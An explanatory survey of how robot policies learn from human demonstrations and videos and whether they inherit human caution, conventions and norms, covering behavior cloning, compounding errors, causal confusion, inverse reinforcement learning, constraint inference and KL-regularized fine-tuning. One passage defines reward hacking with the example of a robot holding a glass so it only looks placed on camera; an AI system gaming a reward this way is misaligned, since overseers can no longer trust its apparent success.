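# Human demonstrations and human videos as priors for robot behavior

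## How robots learn from demonstrations and videos of people

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods for training robots on recordings of people doing tasks. Each recording is called a *demonstration*. Engineers use the demonstrations to train a neural network, called a *policy*, to reproduce what the person did. The policy maps what the robot observes, such as camera images and its joint positions, to its next action. The older alternative is to program the motions by hand, which works much better for a welding arm on a fixed line than for a robot in a kitchen.

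Some people now make these recordings as a job. Fernando Flores can spend eight hours a day steering a robot as it repeatedly pours a cup of coffee (The Spokesman-Review, *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*, 2026). In China, companies fit people with head-mounted cameras and sensors (Zhou, *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings*, 2026). In November 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of first-person recordings with head and hand tracking, a tenth of its internal collection (O’Shei, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, 2026).

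People in such recordings do more than finish the task. Suppose a robot carrying a full glass of water is told to "put the glass on the table", and someone is sitting there. A person carrying the glass would probably also slow down over the last few centimeters, keep clear of the sitter's elbow, wait if the sitter reached for the salt, and set the glass down away from the edge. A robot that learned from hundreds of such people might have picked up these habits even though they weren't in the instruction, or it might have learned only how to get a glass onto a table.

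### Four routes from a person to a policy

The most direct route runs through the robot itself. In *teleoperation* a person controls the robot remotely while a computer logs what the robot senses and what commands it receives. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *HABIT*, had operators steer two robot arms with the hand controllers of a virtual-reality headset and recorded ten camera frames a second. At that rate a twenty-second carry of the glass gives 200 observations, each with the command that went with it. *Behavior cloning* trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the demonstrator's observation. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, give its loss, the quantity that training drives down. In plainer notation it fits on one line:

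$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log \pi_\theta\big(\text{action}_{i,t}\ \big|\ \text{seen}_{i,t},\ \text{instruction}_i\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $T_i$ is the number of steps in demonstration $i$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The action is what the operator did at step $t$, and "seen" stands for everything observed up to that step. The loss falls as the policy assigns higher probability to the operator's actions. It has no term for spilled water or for the person at the table, so matching the operators' speed near that person lowers the loss, whether they slowed down or rushed.

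Many current policies predict a short run of actions from a single observation and carry it out before observing again. Li and colleagues treat this interval as a blind spot that an attacker could exploit, but it also matters when there is no attacker. If a hand enters the glass's path during the interval, the robot won't respond until its next observation, however considerate the operators were.

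Teleoperation is slow and ties the data to one machine, so researchers also use video of people doing tasks with their own hands. Video is plentiful but contains no robot commands. One solution is to treat the human hand as another robot. A headset tracks the wrist and fingertips, or software estimates their positions from the images, and the policy learns to predict where the hand will move next. For example, *Humanoid Policy ~ Human Policy (2025)* uses one shared space of states and actions for people and humanoid robots, and converts predicted hand movements into robot movements.

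Converting human movements into robot commands loses information. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* that a human hand has many more independent joints than a two-jawed gripper, so different human grips can become the same robot command, and some human movements have no robot equivalent. The differences between humans and robots in body, senses and strength are called the *embodiment gap*. Force is particularly hard to learn from video. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hand-Object Interaction in the Age of Large Foundation Models* that seeing a hand close to an object does not show whether they touch, or how hard. A video of someone carrying the glass therefore shows its speed and path fairly well, but hardly shows how hard the fingers press.

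Human video can also train a robot's perception or prediction without the use of hand motion. Feng and colleagues describe several versions of this approach. Some models learn general visual features from the video, which a robot policy then takes as input. Others compress the change between two frames into a short code, so that the second frame can be reconstructed from the first frame and the code. The code then substitutes for the action, which the video doesn't record. Still others learn to predict future frames directly. In each version, the actual commands usually come later, from robot data. A policy trained this way could learn how scenes tend to unfold, for instance that people carry full glasses upright and rarely pass them in front of someone's face.

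Finally, engineers can turn video into a reward, a score for how well a robot is doing. A *reward prior* is a reward function, or part of one, learned from recordings of people. The most common kind is a *progress reward*, which measures how far a scene has advanced toward the finished task. In the glass example, the score would rise as the glass neared the table, but it might not drop if the glass brushed the sitter's sleeve.

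### The usual order of training

Most general-purpose robot policies now combine several of these routes in a fixed order. They begin as models of images and text, trained on large amounts of internet data. Engineers then add a component that outputs movements and train the whole model on demonstrations. The result is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and an instruction and returns robot actions. Some are then trained further with reinforcement learning, called *RL fine-tuning*, in which the robot tries the task and a reward scores its attempts.

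*Qwen-VLA* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a recent training recipe in detail. It starts from an existing image-and-text model and first teaches the movement component to produce actions from text alone. Training then continues on a mixture that includes robot demonstrations, first-person recordings of people, simulated runs and navigation data. Next, fine-tuning on demonstrations specializes the model for particular tasks. Finally, reinforcement learning optimizes task success rather than imitation, so human behavior enters mainly in the middle of the recipe.

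Developers add that final stage because policies trained only on demonstrations often fail too frequently for practical use. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) raised pretrained VLAs to 30 successes in 30 attempts on every task they evaluated, using an average of 19 minutes of additional robot data. Many robots never go through this stage, though. As of October 2026, fine-tuning on demonstrations was still a dominant way of adapting VLAs to new tasks, according to *OGPO* (2026).

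A policy's *behavioral prior* is the set of tendencies it has from human data before any reinforcement learning (RL). The *reference policy*, usually trained on human data, is the policy that RL fine-tuning starts from or that engineers keep the new policy close to. They often do this with a *KL penalty*, a penalty during training that grows as the new policy's action probabilities move away from those of the reference policy.

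A reward based only on task success gives the same score to a gentle delivery and to one that passes very close to the sitter's eye. The second is an *unsafe success*, a run that completes the task but breaks a safety condition on the way. It differs from *reward hacking*, in which a robot scores well without doing what the reward was meant to measure, for example by holding the glass where it looks on camera as if it is resting on the table.

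A vision-language-action (VLA) model starts from a model already trained on images and text, which makes it hard to know what it learned from demonstrations. That text includes a lot of writing about hot drinks, small children and wet electronics. If the robot keeps a glass away from a laptop, it may have learned to do so from the operators' demonstrations or from the text, and we can't tell which by watching it.

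### Skill, manner, convention and norm

Claims that robots "learn human behavior" conflate several things, including skill, manner and caution. *Skill* is the ability to get the result, such as a full glass standing upright on the table. *Manner* is how the robot achieves it, meaning its speed, its force and the distance it keeps. *Caution* is the part of manner that lowers the risk of harm, such as moving slowly, pressing gently, keeping away or stopping.

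A *convention* is a shared way of doing something where other ways would also work. If the robot and the sitter both reach for the same spot on the table, either could go first, and this works as long as both expect the same one to wait. The robot can't work out from physics which one that is. It has to learn this from people, by instruction or by example, so conventions are the most natural candidate for something that only human data can supply.

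A *norm* is a standard for what ought to be done. Norms differ from everything else a recording might pass on because behavior can meet or violate them. For example, a video of a waiter reaching across a guest's face to put down a glass shows skill, manner and perhaps the local convention about which side to serve from, but it also shows the waiter breaking a norm. Behavior cloning treats the reach as one more action to predict. If most waiters in the dataset go around the guest, the policy will tend to do the same, but only because that action is more frequent. It will also learn to reach across guests on busy evenings if most waiters do so then.

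A norm may be bad even if a robot copies it perfectly. Steinert and Coggins of Delft University of Technology dispute the assumption, which many researchers in robotics and machine ethics seem to make, that norms represent good behavior that social robots should learn. For example, a household may have a settled rule about who gets served first that one of its members would like to end.

A robot can also succeed at a task without moving the way its demonstrator did, even when the task is very simple. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, tested this with Fitts' law, which holds that the time a person takes to make an aiming movement grows with its difficulty, $\log_2(2D/W)$, where $D$ is the distance to the target and $W$ its width. A person guided a humanoid robot's arm by hand, 99 times, from a starting point to a two-centimeter square between 20 and 50 centimeters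 away. Fitts' law accounted for 74% of the variation in the person's movement times. Liu and colleagues then trained a policy on these runs by behavior cloning. In simulation, the policy's movement times increased with difficulty at roughly the same rate as the person's, but the law accounted for only 60% of their variation. On the physical robot, the relationship broke down. With the joints set soft, the arm sagged under gravity. Stiffer joints raised the success rate but did not restore the human timing. In both simulation and reality, the policy also often reached the target and then circled it instead of stopping, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a loss function that gives little guidance once the error is small.

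The test covered one robot, one operator and one task, and the robot ran without feedback from its sensors, a harsher condition than most robots face. Still, the result distinguishes between losing a human habit in training and losing it afterward, when the robot's body carries out the motion. A robot that brought a full glass to the table in the time a person takes, but then hovered above it, would have gained little from copying people.

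### Two views of what robots inherit

The hypothesis is that robots inherit human caution and conventions from recordings without anyone telling them to. Some robot builders have publicly made similar claims. Bernt Børnich, founder of the humanoid maker 1X Technologies, told an NVIDIA podcast that for robots to show nuances such as care around a pet or holding a door for an elderly person, "they have to live and learn among us". Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI software at Tesla, goes further, writing that robots trained on human data "learn values that are aligned with what humans value", in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. The examples there are driving decisions, such as whether to steer around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane, but Elluswamy expects the same architecture to carry over to Tesla's humanoid robot.

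Both men sell the robots they are describing, and neither reports a test of his claim. Their claims also differ. Børnich talks about robots learning around people who react to them, and 1X combines demonstrations with reinforcement learning and real-world data. Elluswamy's claim is only about data, and it concerns values, which are norms rather than manner in the terms used above.

The opposing view is that robots inherit only patterns of motion. On this view, the policy slows down near the table because operators slowed down when the camera showed a similar image. If the person sat somewhere unusual, the arm would still slow down near the table but move at full speed near the person. *JEDI (2026)*, a paper on robots that copy demonstrations given to them on the spot, warns that a policy that follows demonstrations will also follow wrong or harmful ones, so a deployed robot needs independent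 safety limits. This warning fits the opposing view but does not refute the hypothesis, since a policy that copies everything would also copy caution wherever people reliably show it. The two views differ on what happens in situations the demonstrators never encountered.

Song and colleagues hold a position between the two, based on a task in which a robot and a person sort waste at the same table. In an early version, operators paused the robot's arms in place when the person came close, and the policy trained on those recordings frequently collided with the person. The team then told operators to pull the arms back, and the policy trained on the new recordings learned to move out of the way. Song and colleagues concluded that considerate behavior emerges when operators demonstrate it consistently, and that just having a person in the scene is not enough.

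In a second episode from the same project, by contrast, the policy learned more than a motion pattern in the narrow sense. The robot had to wait for a person to point at an object, but in early recordings people pointed immediately, and the policy started moving before any gesture appeared. After the team varied the delay up to 30 seconds, the policy waited as long as four minutes. No recording contained a wait that long, so the policy was responding to the gesture rather than replaying a memorized pause. It is debatable whether this counts as learning a convention or just a better trigger.

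Both episodes are observations from development, without counts of trials. In both, somebody deliberately changed what the operators or their partners did, so neither shows a robot learning caution that nobody thought to ask for. Stopping and retreating are equally polite at a dinner table, but only retreating worked, which suggests that the details of a habit matter more than the good intentions behind it.

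### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Theory can establish which features of a demonstration a training loss can reproduce, and under what assumptions, but we have to measure real operators to find out whether they behave carefully in the first place. Operators carrying full glasses might not slow down near a seated person, which would leave the robot no caution to learn, or they might slow down only because the remote controls are awkward, rather than out of care for the person.

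Experiments that transfer skills from human video to robots show whether anything carries over despite the differences between human and robot bodies. They mostly measure whether the robot finishes the task, which it can do without reproducing any of the manner in which the person did it. Safety tests measure manner directly by placing a person or a hazard in the scene and counting how often the robot completes the task unsafely. The most informative design compares two policies that differ only in their demonstrations, because a single policy's careful behavior could come from a slow motor or from the text in its pretraining.

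Reinforcement-learning studies can show how much of a habit remains when the reward favors different behavior. Simulated driving and games are particularly useful for studying conventions, because researchers can build situations with two equally good solutions and check whether an agent picks the one people use. The stakes are highest for robots and cars in service, but the causes of their behavior are also the hardest to identify. Liu and colleagues warn that such a machine's behavior reflects its controllers, safety layers and human overseers as well as its learned model. A robot may hand over a glass slowly and at a polite distance because of a speed limit set by an engineer.

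## What theory says a demonstration can pass on

A policy that matched careful operators perfectly would be as careful as they were in every situation they recorded. The theory of imitation is mostly about the limits of this result. Robots reach situations that nobody recorded, recordings leave out the operators' reasons, and reinforcement learning can later make a robot faster but less careful.

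### Situations nobody recorded

The behavior-cloning loss adds up terms for recorded moments only, so two policies that give the operators' actions the same probabilities at those moments have the same loss, whatever they do elsewhere. If no recording of the glass task shows a toddler walking up to the table, a policy that stops for the toddler can have the same loss as one that swings the glass through at head height. The trained robot will still do something when a toddler appears, because a neural network returns an action for any image. That action may be sensible, but the demonstrations didn't determine it. It depends on the network's design, its earlier training on images and text, and how it happens to extend patterns from the recorded scenes.

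A robot's own small mistakes can also carry it away from the recorded situations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such *compounding errors* can make the cost of imitation grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

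$$J(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost over $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi^*)$ is the operator's. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the chance that the policy picks a different action from the operator in a situation the operator visited. The square appears because a mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps, and after it the robot may be somewhere the operator never was, where it can keep making mistakes until the task ends.

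The 20-second carry of the glass has 200 steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, isolated mistakes would average 0.2 per carry, but the bound allows 40. Ross and colleagues point out that some problems do show this quadratic growth, although errors grow more slowly in many tasks. If the glass drifts a centimeter off its path, for example, the scene is usually still much like the recorded ones.

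Their remedy, DAgger, lets the robot act and then asks the expert what they would have done in the situations it reached. It adds the answers to the dataset and retrains the policy. For the glass, this means letting a half-trained robot drift toward the sitter's elbow so that someone can label the right response. Using a dummy in the chair would be safer, provided the policy later treats a person as it treated the dummy.

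The worst case is harsher for continuous actions, which include robot commands such as joint angles. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied smooth policies that return one fixed action for each situation, or that action plus random noise with the same distribution in every situation. They proved that for some tasks, any such policy's error in operation exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats the proof as definitive evidence that a better learning procedure alone can't remove the problem.

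The proof relies on specially constructed systems, so it doesn't show that an ordinary robot arm will fail this way. Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid the failure. One is to commit to several actions at a time, as many current policies already do, though the robot then acts for longer without new observations.

Another way around it is to use demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. If careful operators always keep the glass 30 centimeters from the sitter's elbow, the robot gets no example of backing away from 10 centimeters. Operators who sometimes drift close and correct themselves would supply such examples, but also examples of drifting close. Starting some recordings with the arm already too near mostly avoids this problem, because the operator then only has to demonstrate the retreat.

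### Slowing down for the wrong thing

A policy can also fail in scenes that look familiar if it relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of what causes it, an error called *causal confusion*. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two driving policies. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the driver's actions well, but the first learns to brake when the light is on. This fails when the policy drives the car itself, because the light comes on only once the policy has braked.

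They tested the idea by adding the expert's previous action to what the policy could observe. In the video game Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted unseen expert moves better than the policy that didn't, but played worse. They also cite a simulated driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in which one policy could see the car's recent path and the other couldn't. The policy with the history predicted human driving better, but it drove about half as far as the other and averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4, with large variation in both figures.

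If the glass recordings show a placemat when, and only when, someone is sitting at the table, slowing down for the placemat has the same loss as slowing down for the person. *CIVIL* (2025) gives a similar case from robot manipulation, in which a cup always stands next to a bowl during training. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl, and so learn the action without the reason for it.

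*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with a particularly common form, in which the policy mostly repeats its previous action. An operator who is moving slowly will almost always still be moving slowly a tenth of a second later, so repeating the last action predicts the next one very well. A copycat arm would keep whatever speed it had when it approached the sitter.

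Checking the policy against more demonstrations of the same kind won't expose the problem, because the placemat and the person appear together in those too. To separate the two, the method of de Haan and colleagues trains one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then searches for the subset that matters. It either asks the expert about situations in which policies that use different subsets disagree, or runs those policies and compares their rewards. Comparing rewards works poorly for learning caution if the reward only counts delivered glasses, because a robot that slows for placemats delivers as many as one that slows for people.

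Song and colleagues' robot probably had this type of problem when it moved before anyone pointed, responding to elapsed time instead of the gesture until the team varied the delay. The theory suggests breaking such links for every habit that matters, for example by recording some demonstrations with only the placemat present and others with only the person.

### The operator's reasons

Even a robot that knew exactly what operators would do in every situation wouldn't know why, and it would need to know why to improve on them or adapt their habits to a different body. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover the reasons by looking for a reward function that the person's behavior maximizes. The central difficulty, which Ng and Russell described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is that many reward functions make the same behavior optimal. A reward that is zero everywhere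 is always one of them, because it makes every action equally good. They proposed choosing a reward under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by as much as possible, but this doesn't show that the chosen reward is the person's.

An operator who slowly lowers a full glass beside a seated person may want to protect that person, keep the table dry or spare a tired wrist. More varied recordings can distinguish some of these reasons. If the operator is just as slow with an empty glass, they aren't slowing down to avoid spills, and if they speed up when the chair is empty, they are probably slowing down to protect the person. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a formal version of this for a class of models in which the demonstrator favors better actions but acts with some randomness. In those models, demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments can identify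 that reward.

That result depends on knowing how the person turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They split behavior into a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into actions, with all its biases and mistakes. They show that any reward fits any behavior if the planner is free to vary. An operator who wants to keep the sitter dry and is good at it behaves like one who wants to soak the sitter and always chooses the worst way to do it. Watching them in more situations doesn't help, because they act the same way in every one.

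Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help much either. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so the would-be soaker is about as simple an explanation as the considerate operator. Some empty explanations are simpler still, such as a reward of one for whatever the operator happened to do. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs assumptions about what people value or how they go wrong that it can't get from observation. They compare this to Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

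People share enough assumptions about each other to rule out at once that the operator is trying to soak the guest, and an engineer can build the same assumptions into a robot. The ambiguity that matters in practice is among ordinary motives, such as keeping the table dry or sparing a tired wrist. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyzes how much ambiguity various models of behavior leave, and concludes that removing all of it will never be realistic, except possibly in very narrow domains.

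This is harmless for a robot that only copies, as long as it stays in recorded situations, where every motive calls for the same slow placement. When something changes, the motives call for different actions. A robot has no wrist to tire, so it could reasonably speed up if the demonstrator was slow because of tiredness, but not if the demonstrator was slow because of the sitter.

### What it means when operators never do something

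Caution often consists of not doing something. None of the operators passes the glass over the sitter's lap, although that may be the shortest route. None of them twirls the glass either, which would be useless, or presses the emergency stop, which nobody needed. A robot that treated every action missing from the recordings as forbidden would avoid the lap, but it also would not press the emergency stop even when it was needed.

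*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives a way to tell some of these apart. The method starts from a known reward, such as minus one for each second, and assumes that people take higher-reward routes more often, in proportion to $e^{\text{reward}}$. It then searches for the prohibition that would make the demonstrations most probable. A good candidate rules out routes that people were expected to take often but never took, and none that they did take.

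Suppose the route over the lap takes 4 seconds, the route behind the chair 6, and a long way around the room 20. With nothing forbidden, the model gives the lap route a probability of 88%, the chair route 12%, and the long way about one in ten million. If ten demonstrations all go behind the chair, their combined probability is below one in a billion. Forbidding the lap route raises it to nearly one. Forbidding the long way barely changes it, because the model already makes that route very unlikely, so the method doesn't add that prohibition.

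In Scobee and Sastry's simulated test, the same reasoning missed a real constraint on a diagonal move away from the goal, because no sensible agent would have made that move anyway. They also tested the method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. The algorithm first learned a reward from people crossing the empty floor, then correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle from the new paths, but it also marked three patches of open floor as forbidden. If the algorithm may forbid any combination of actions, the best fit is always to forbid everything that nobody demonstrated, including using the emergency stop. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple prohibition at a time and stopping when the next one would improve the fit too little.

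The method also requires that no demonstration break the rule, so it is poorly suited to norms that people keep only most of the time. If one operator passes the glass over the lap, the method rules out a prohibition on doing so, even if 99 others went around. Behavior cloning would handle this better, since it would learn to take the lap route about once in a hundred trips.

The model can also mistake a convention for a constraint. If setting the glass down on the left or the right takes equally long and ten operators all choose the left, the model assigns that a probability of 1 in 1,024 if both sides are allowed, so it infers that the right side is forbidden. A robot acting on this inference would not set the glass on the right even if a left-handed guest asked.

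### The forgone shortcut

Shortcuts that a skilled demonstrator passes up can help resolve this ambiguity, because the demonstrator must have had a reason to avoid them, and that reason reveals a constraint. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) turns this idea into an algorithm that looks for trajectories that score better on the task's objective than the demonstrated one and break no known rule. If the demonstrator was safe and close enough to optimal, each such trajectory must break an unknown rule. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) uses the same inference in a system that controls robots from language instructions. The system simulates random inputs and labels those that score better than the demonstration as violations.

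Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, do not need to know the robot's physics in advance. They learn a local model of it from the demonstrations, generate nearby motions that would have earned more reward, and treat these as evidence of what is forbidden. They also use the fact that a limit influences an optimal demonstrator only where they are right up against it. If operators always pass 20 centimeters from the elbow when 15 would be quicker, the limit is probably at 20. In simulation, the method recovered constraints better than earlier ones that learn from fixed datasets, without any recordings of unsafe behavior. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that requests a few especially informative demonstrations, which worked both in simulation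 and on physical hardware.

Demonstrations can reveal constraints, but only if the algorithm knows what the operator was trying to achieve. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, and that methods usually resolve this ambiguity by assuming the reward is known. An operator paid by the hour may not care about saving two seconds, so taking a longer route may reveal very little about constraints. An operator who strongly dislikes reaching over people but would do it in a fire behaves the same in ordinary recordings as one who considers it forbidden.

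The operator must also have been able to take the shortcut. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) assume that the operator could not. Even an expert moves an arm slowly and in broken-up motions with a joystick that controls only a few directions at a time. Their method keeps only the demonstrators' progress toward the goal, and the robot learns its own way there by reinforcement learning. On a real arm, this method completed a pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for plain imitation.

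Given the same slow recording of someone using a joystick to make a robot carry a glass, a constraint-learning method would treat the faster motions as forbidden, while this method would train the robot to use them. Both would be reasonable. We can't tell from the recording alone which is right, but we could from a video of the same person carrying the glass by hand. If they still slow down near the sitter, the joystick probably isn't the cause.

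### What a KL penalty preserves

How much of a habit survives RL fine-tuning under a KL penalty follows from a short calculation. Let $q(a)$ be the reference policy's probability for action $a$, $p(a)$ the new policy's probability, and $r(a)$ the reward. Training maximizes

$$\sum_a p(a)\,r(a)\ -\ \beta\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

where the second sum is the KL divergence and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the best $p$, moving a sliver of probability from one action to another can't gain anything. The marginal value of probability, $r(a)-\beta\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}-\beta$, must therefore be the same for every action. Solving for $p(a)$ gives

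$$p(a)=\frac{q(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in their paper on the robot policy $\pi^*_{0.6}$, call this a well-known result and base their training method on a close relative of it. Their version replaces the reward with the *advantage*, meaning how much better an action is than the reference policy's average. For a single choice this gives the same probabilities, because subtracting the same average from every reward changes nothing.

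Suppose the robot can place the glass carefully in 8 seconds or drop it onto the table in 4. The operators nearly always took care, so the reference policy gives the careful placement a probability of 0.9 and the drop 0.1. The reward is minus one per second, a simple version of the time-based rewards that engineers use on real robots. The odds of a careful placement start at 9 to 1, and fine-tuning multiplies them by $e^{-4/\beta}$.

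| Careful share before | $\beta$ | Careful-to-fast odds after | Careful share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3.3 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the operators dropped the glass once in a thousand times, but the optimal robot still drops it three times out of four. Rarity offers less protection than one might expect because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability. A robot that always dropped the glass would have a KL divergence of $\log 10$, about 2.3, from the 0.9 policy. At $\beta = 1$ that is a penalty of 2.3 seconds, less than the 3.6 seconds that always dropping saves on average. With the 0.999 policy, drops are a hundred times rarer, but the divergence rises only to 6.9.

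The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. If the engineers measured time in tenths of a second instead of seconds, a $\beta$ of 4 would protect the habit only as well as 0.4 does here, and the careful share would fall below one in a thousand. With no penalty, the optimum is to drop the glass every time. By the same arithmetic, a reward that mistakenly scores the wrong object higher can make a rare wrong grasp common.

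Under the formula, a convention should survive if it doesn't affect the reward. If operators put the glass on the sitter's left 90% of the time and the reward is the same for both sides, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is also the same, and the share stays at 0.9 for any $\beta$. Caution takes time, so a reward for speed reduces it unless the reward also favors being careful. For example, adding a four-second penalty for each drop would make the careful and faster placements equal in reward and restore the operators' 0.9 share.

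All this describes the optimum, which training may not reach. A robot that starts out dropping the glass once in a thousand times has an 82% chance of making 200 attempts without a drop, in which case it can't learn that dropping is rewarded. But speed varies continuously, so the robot can reach the optimal speed in small steps, each well within what it has already tried. Suppose the operators' placement times follow a bell curve around 8 seconds with a standard deviation of $s$. Multiplying that curve by $e^{-t/\beta}$ gives another bell curve of the same width, centered on $8-s^2/\beta$. At $\beta=0.5$, the robot averages 6 seconds if the operators' standard deviation is one second, and 7.5 seconds if it is half a second.

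Operators therefore protect a habit better when they demonstrate it consistently. They can still provide the varied recordings needed to limit compounding errors by starting from many positions while moving at the same careful speed.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, prove a general limit on such drift for programs that play games. The divergence from a human-imitating policy stays under a ceiling that is inversely proportional to the strength of the penalty. But a ceiling on total divergence doesn't protect any particular habit. The glass robot can abandon careful placement completely with a divergence of 2.3, so a ceiling above that doesn't rule this out.

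Only an action with a reference probability of exactly zero stays excluded whatever the reward, because giving it any probability would make the penalty infinite. Neural policies rarely produce exact zeros. Those that choose from a fixed list of options usually turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, which gives every option a positive probability. Those that add bell-curve noise to a continuous command can in principle produce any command. Many recent VLAs use *flow matching*, which gradually turns random noise into an action, and Amin and colleagues note that such models don't readily provide the probability of a given action. Engineers then can't easily check the reference probability of a fast drop.

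Designers can, however, set an action's probability to zero on purpose. When Jacob and colleagues applied their method to the strategy game Diplomacy, they limited the program to at most 30 actions per player, drawn from those to which the human-imitating policy gave the highest probability. The program could not choose any other action, however large the reward. A similar cutoff would stop the robot from dropping the glass. It would probably also prevent the robot from jerking the glass away from a child who suddenly leaned in, because that movement would be just as rare in the operators' demonstrations.

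## What recordings of people contain and leave out

A robot can copy an operator's caution only if the operator was cautious and the recording shows it. The most direct measurements of such caution come from people carrying glasses of water.

### Carrying a full glass

Lastrico, Carfi and colleagues (2021), in *Careful with That! Observation of Human Movements to Estimate Objects Properties*, asked 15 volunteers to move four identical plastic glasses, one at a time, between shelves and a scale. Two glasses were full to the brim with water and two contained no water. In each pair, coins and screws brought one glass to 167 grams and the other to 667 grams. A motion-capture system tracked markers on the volunteer's hand, while the humanoid robot iCub recorded the movements from across the table with a low-resolution camera.

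The researchers tested whether motion alone could identify which glass a person was holding. They calculated speed, curvature, radius of curvature and angular velocity at every moment in each set of recordings. They trained neural networks on data from all but one volunteer, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each volunteer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| What the network had to recover | Accuracy from motion capture | Accuracy from robot camera |
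|---|---|---|
| Full or dry | 91.7% | 90.5% |
| Heavy or light | 61.8% | 54.5% |

People carried full glasses differently enough for a cheap camera to detect, so ordinary video can contain this kind of caution. Each movement was resampled to the same number of frames, so the networks weren't simply measuring duration, although slower movements still had lower speeds. A simpler network given the original durations reached 95.2% with motion capture and 88.4% with the camera.

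The carefulness figures exclude one volunteer, who was careful with every glass. This person typically took 2.04 seconds to move a dry glass, versus 1.47 seconds for the others, and the motion-capture network did no better than chance on their movements. Including them lowers the averages only slightly, to 91.0% and 89.4%. But a robot trained on this volunteer alone would learn to move water and coins with the same slowness, which is safe but doesn't show that it has learned why care was needed.

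Lastrico, Carfi and colleagues (2021), in *From Movement Kinematics to Object Properties*, then tested live recognition with 11 new people, using only the speed of movement measured by iCub's camera. When people had to steer around columns on a table, the system labeled 81.3% of movements correctly. At the original shelves, it labeled 65.3% correctly and recognized only 38% of the careful movements, which may be partly due to differences in lighting and viewpoint. On short, unobstructed paths of about 40 centimeters across a table, it recognized 2.5% of the careful movements.

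That last failure probably didn't come from the network. On the short paths, neither the duration of the movement nor the shape of its speed profile differed significantly between full and dry glasses. Lastrico and colleagues suggest that people either took no special care when the route was easy or showed their care in something other than speed, such as where they looked.

Many demonstrations used to train robots are short moves across a clear table. If people carry a full glass across 40 centimeters of clear table much as they carry an empty one, thousands of such recordings may teach a robot very little about spilling. Putting more obstacles on the table would probably help more than making more recordings.

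*Property-Aware Robot Object Manipulation* (2021) used 1,001 recorded movements of glasses by 16 volunteers to train models that generate new careful or careless motions for robots. The researchers could label each movement because they knew which glasses had water in them, but most demonstrations come without such a label.

All three studies concern the care people take not to spill water. The volunteers worked at the researchers' institutions and moved the glasses with no one else in the way. People may also slow down near a seated person's elbow, as they do when carrying a full glass, but these experiments didn't test that.

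### What people read into a robot's timing

If a robot does pick up human timing, people may not interpret it as they would a person. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm hand over a cup along the same path with 20 different timings, and asked 61 people online to describe it in their own words. "Careful", "cautious" and "deliberate" were among the 15 most common words for the slow versions but not for the fast ones.

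In a follow-up with 40 participants, a faster arm seemed more confident, and its cup seemed lighter. Pausing on the way made the arm seem less competent, less confident and less natural. A second follow-up compared ways of changing speed, and people rated an arm that started fast and then slowed down highest on everything except the cup's apparent weight. A robot that slows down as the glass nears the table should therefore make a good impression. A robot that stops halfway because someone's hand is in the way may look broken, at least to people who didn't see why it stopped.

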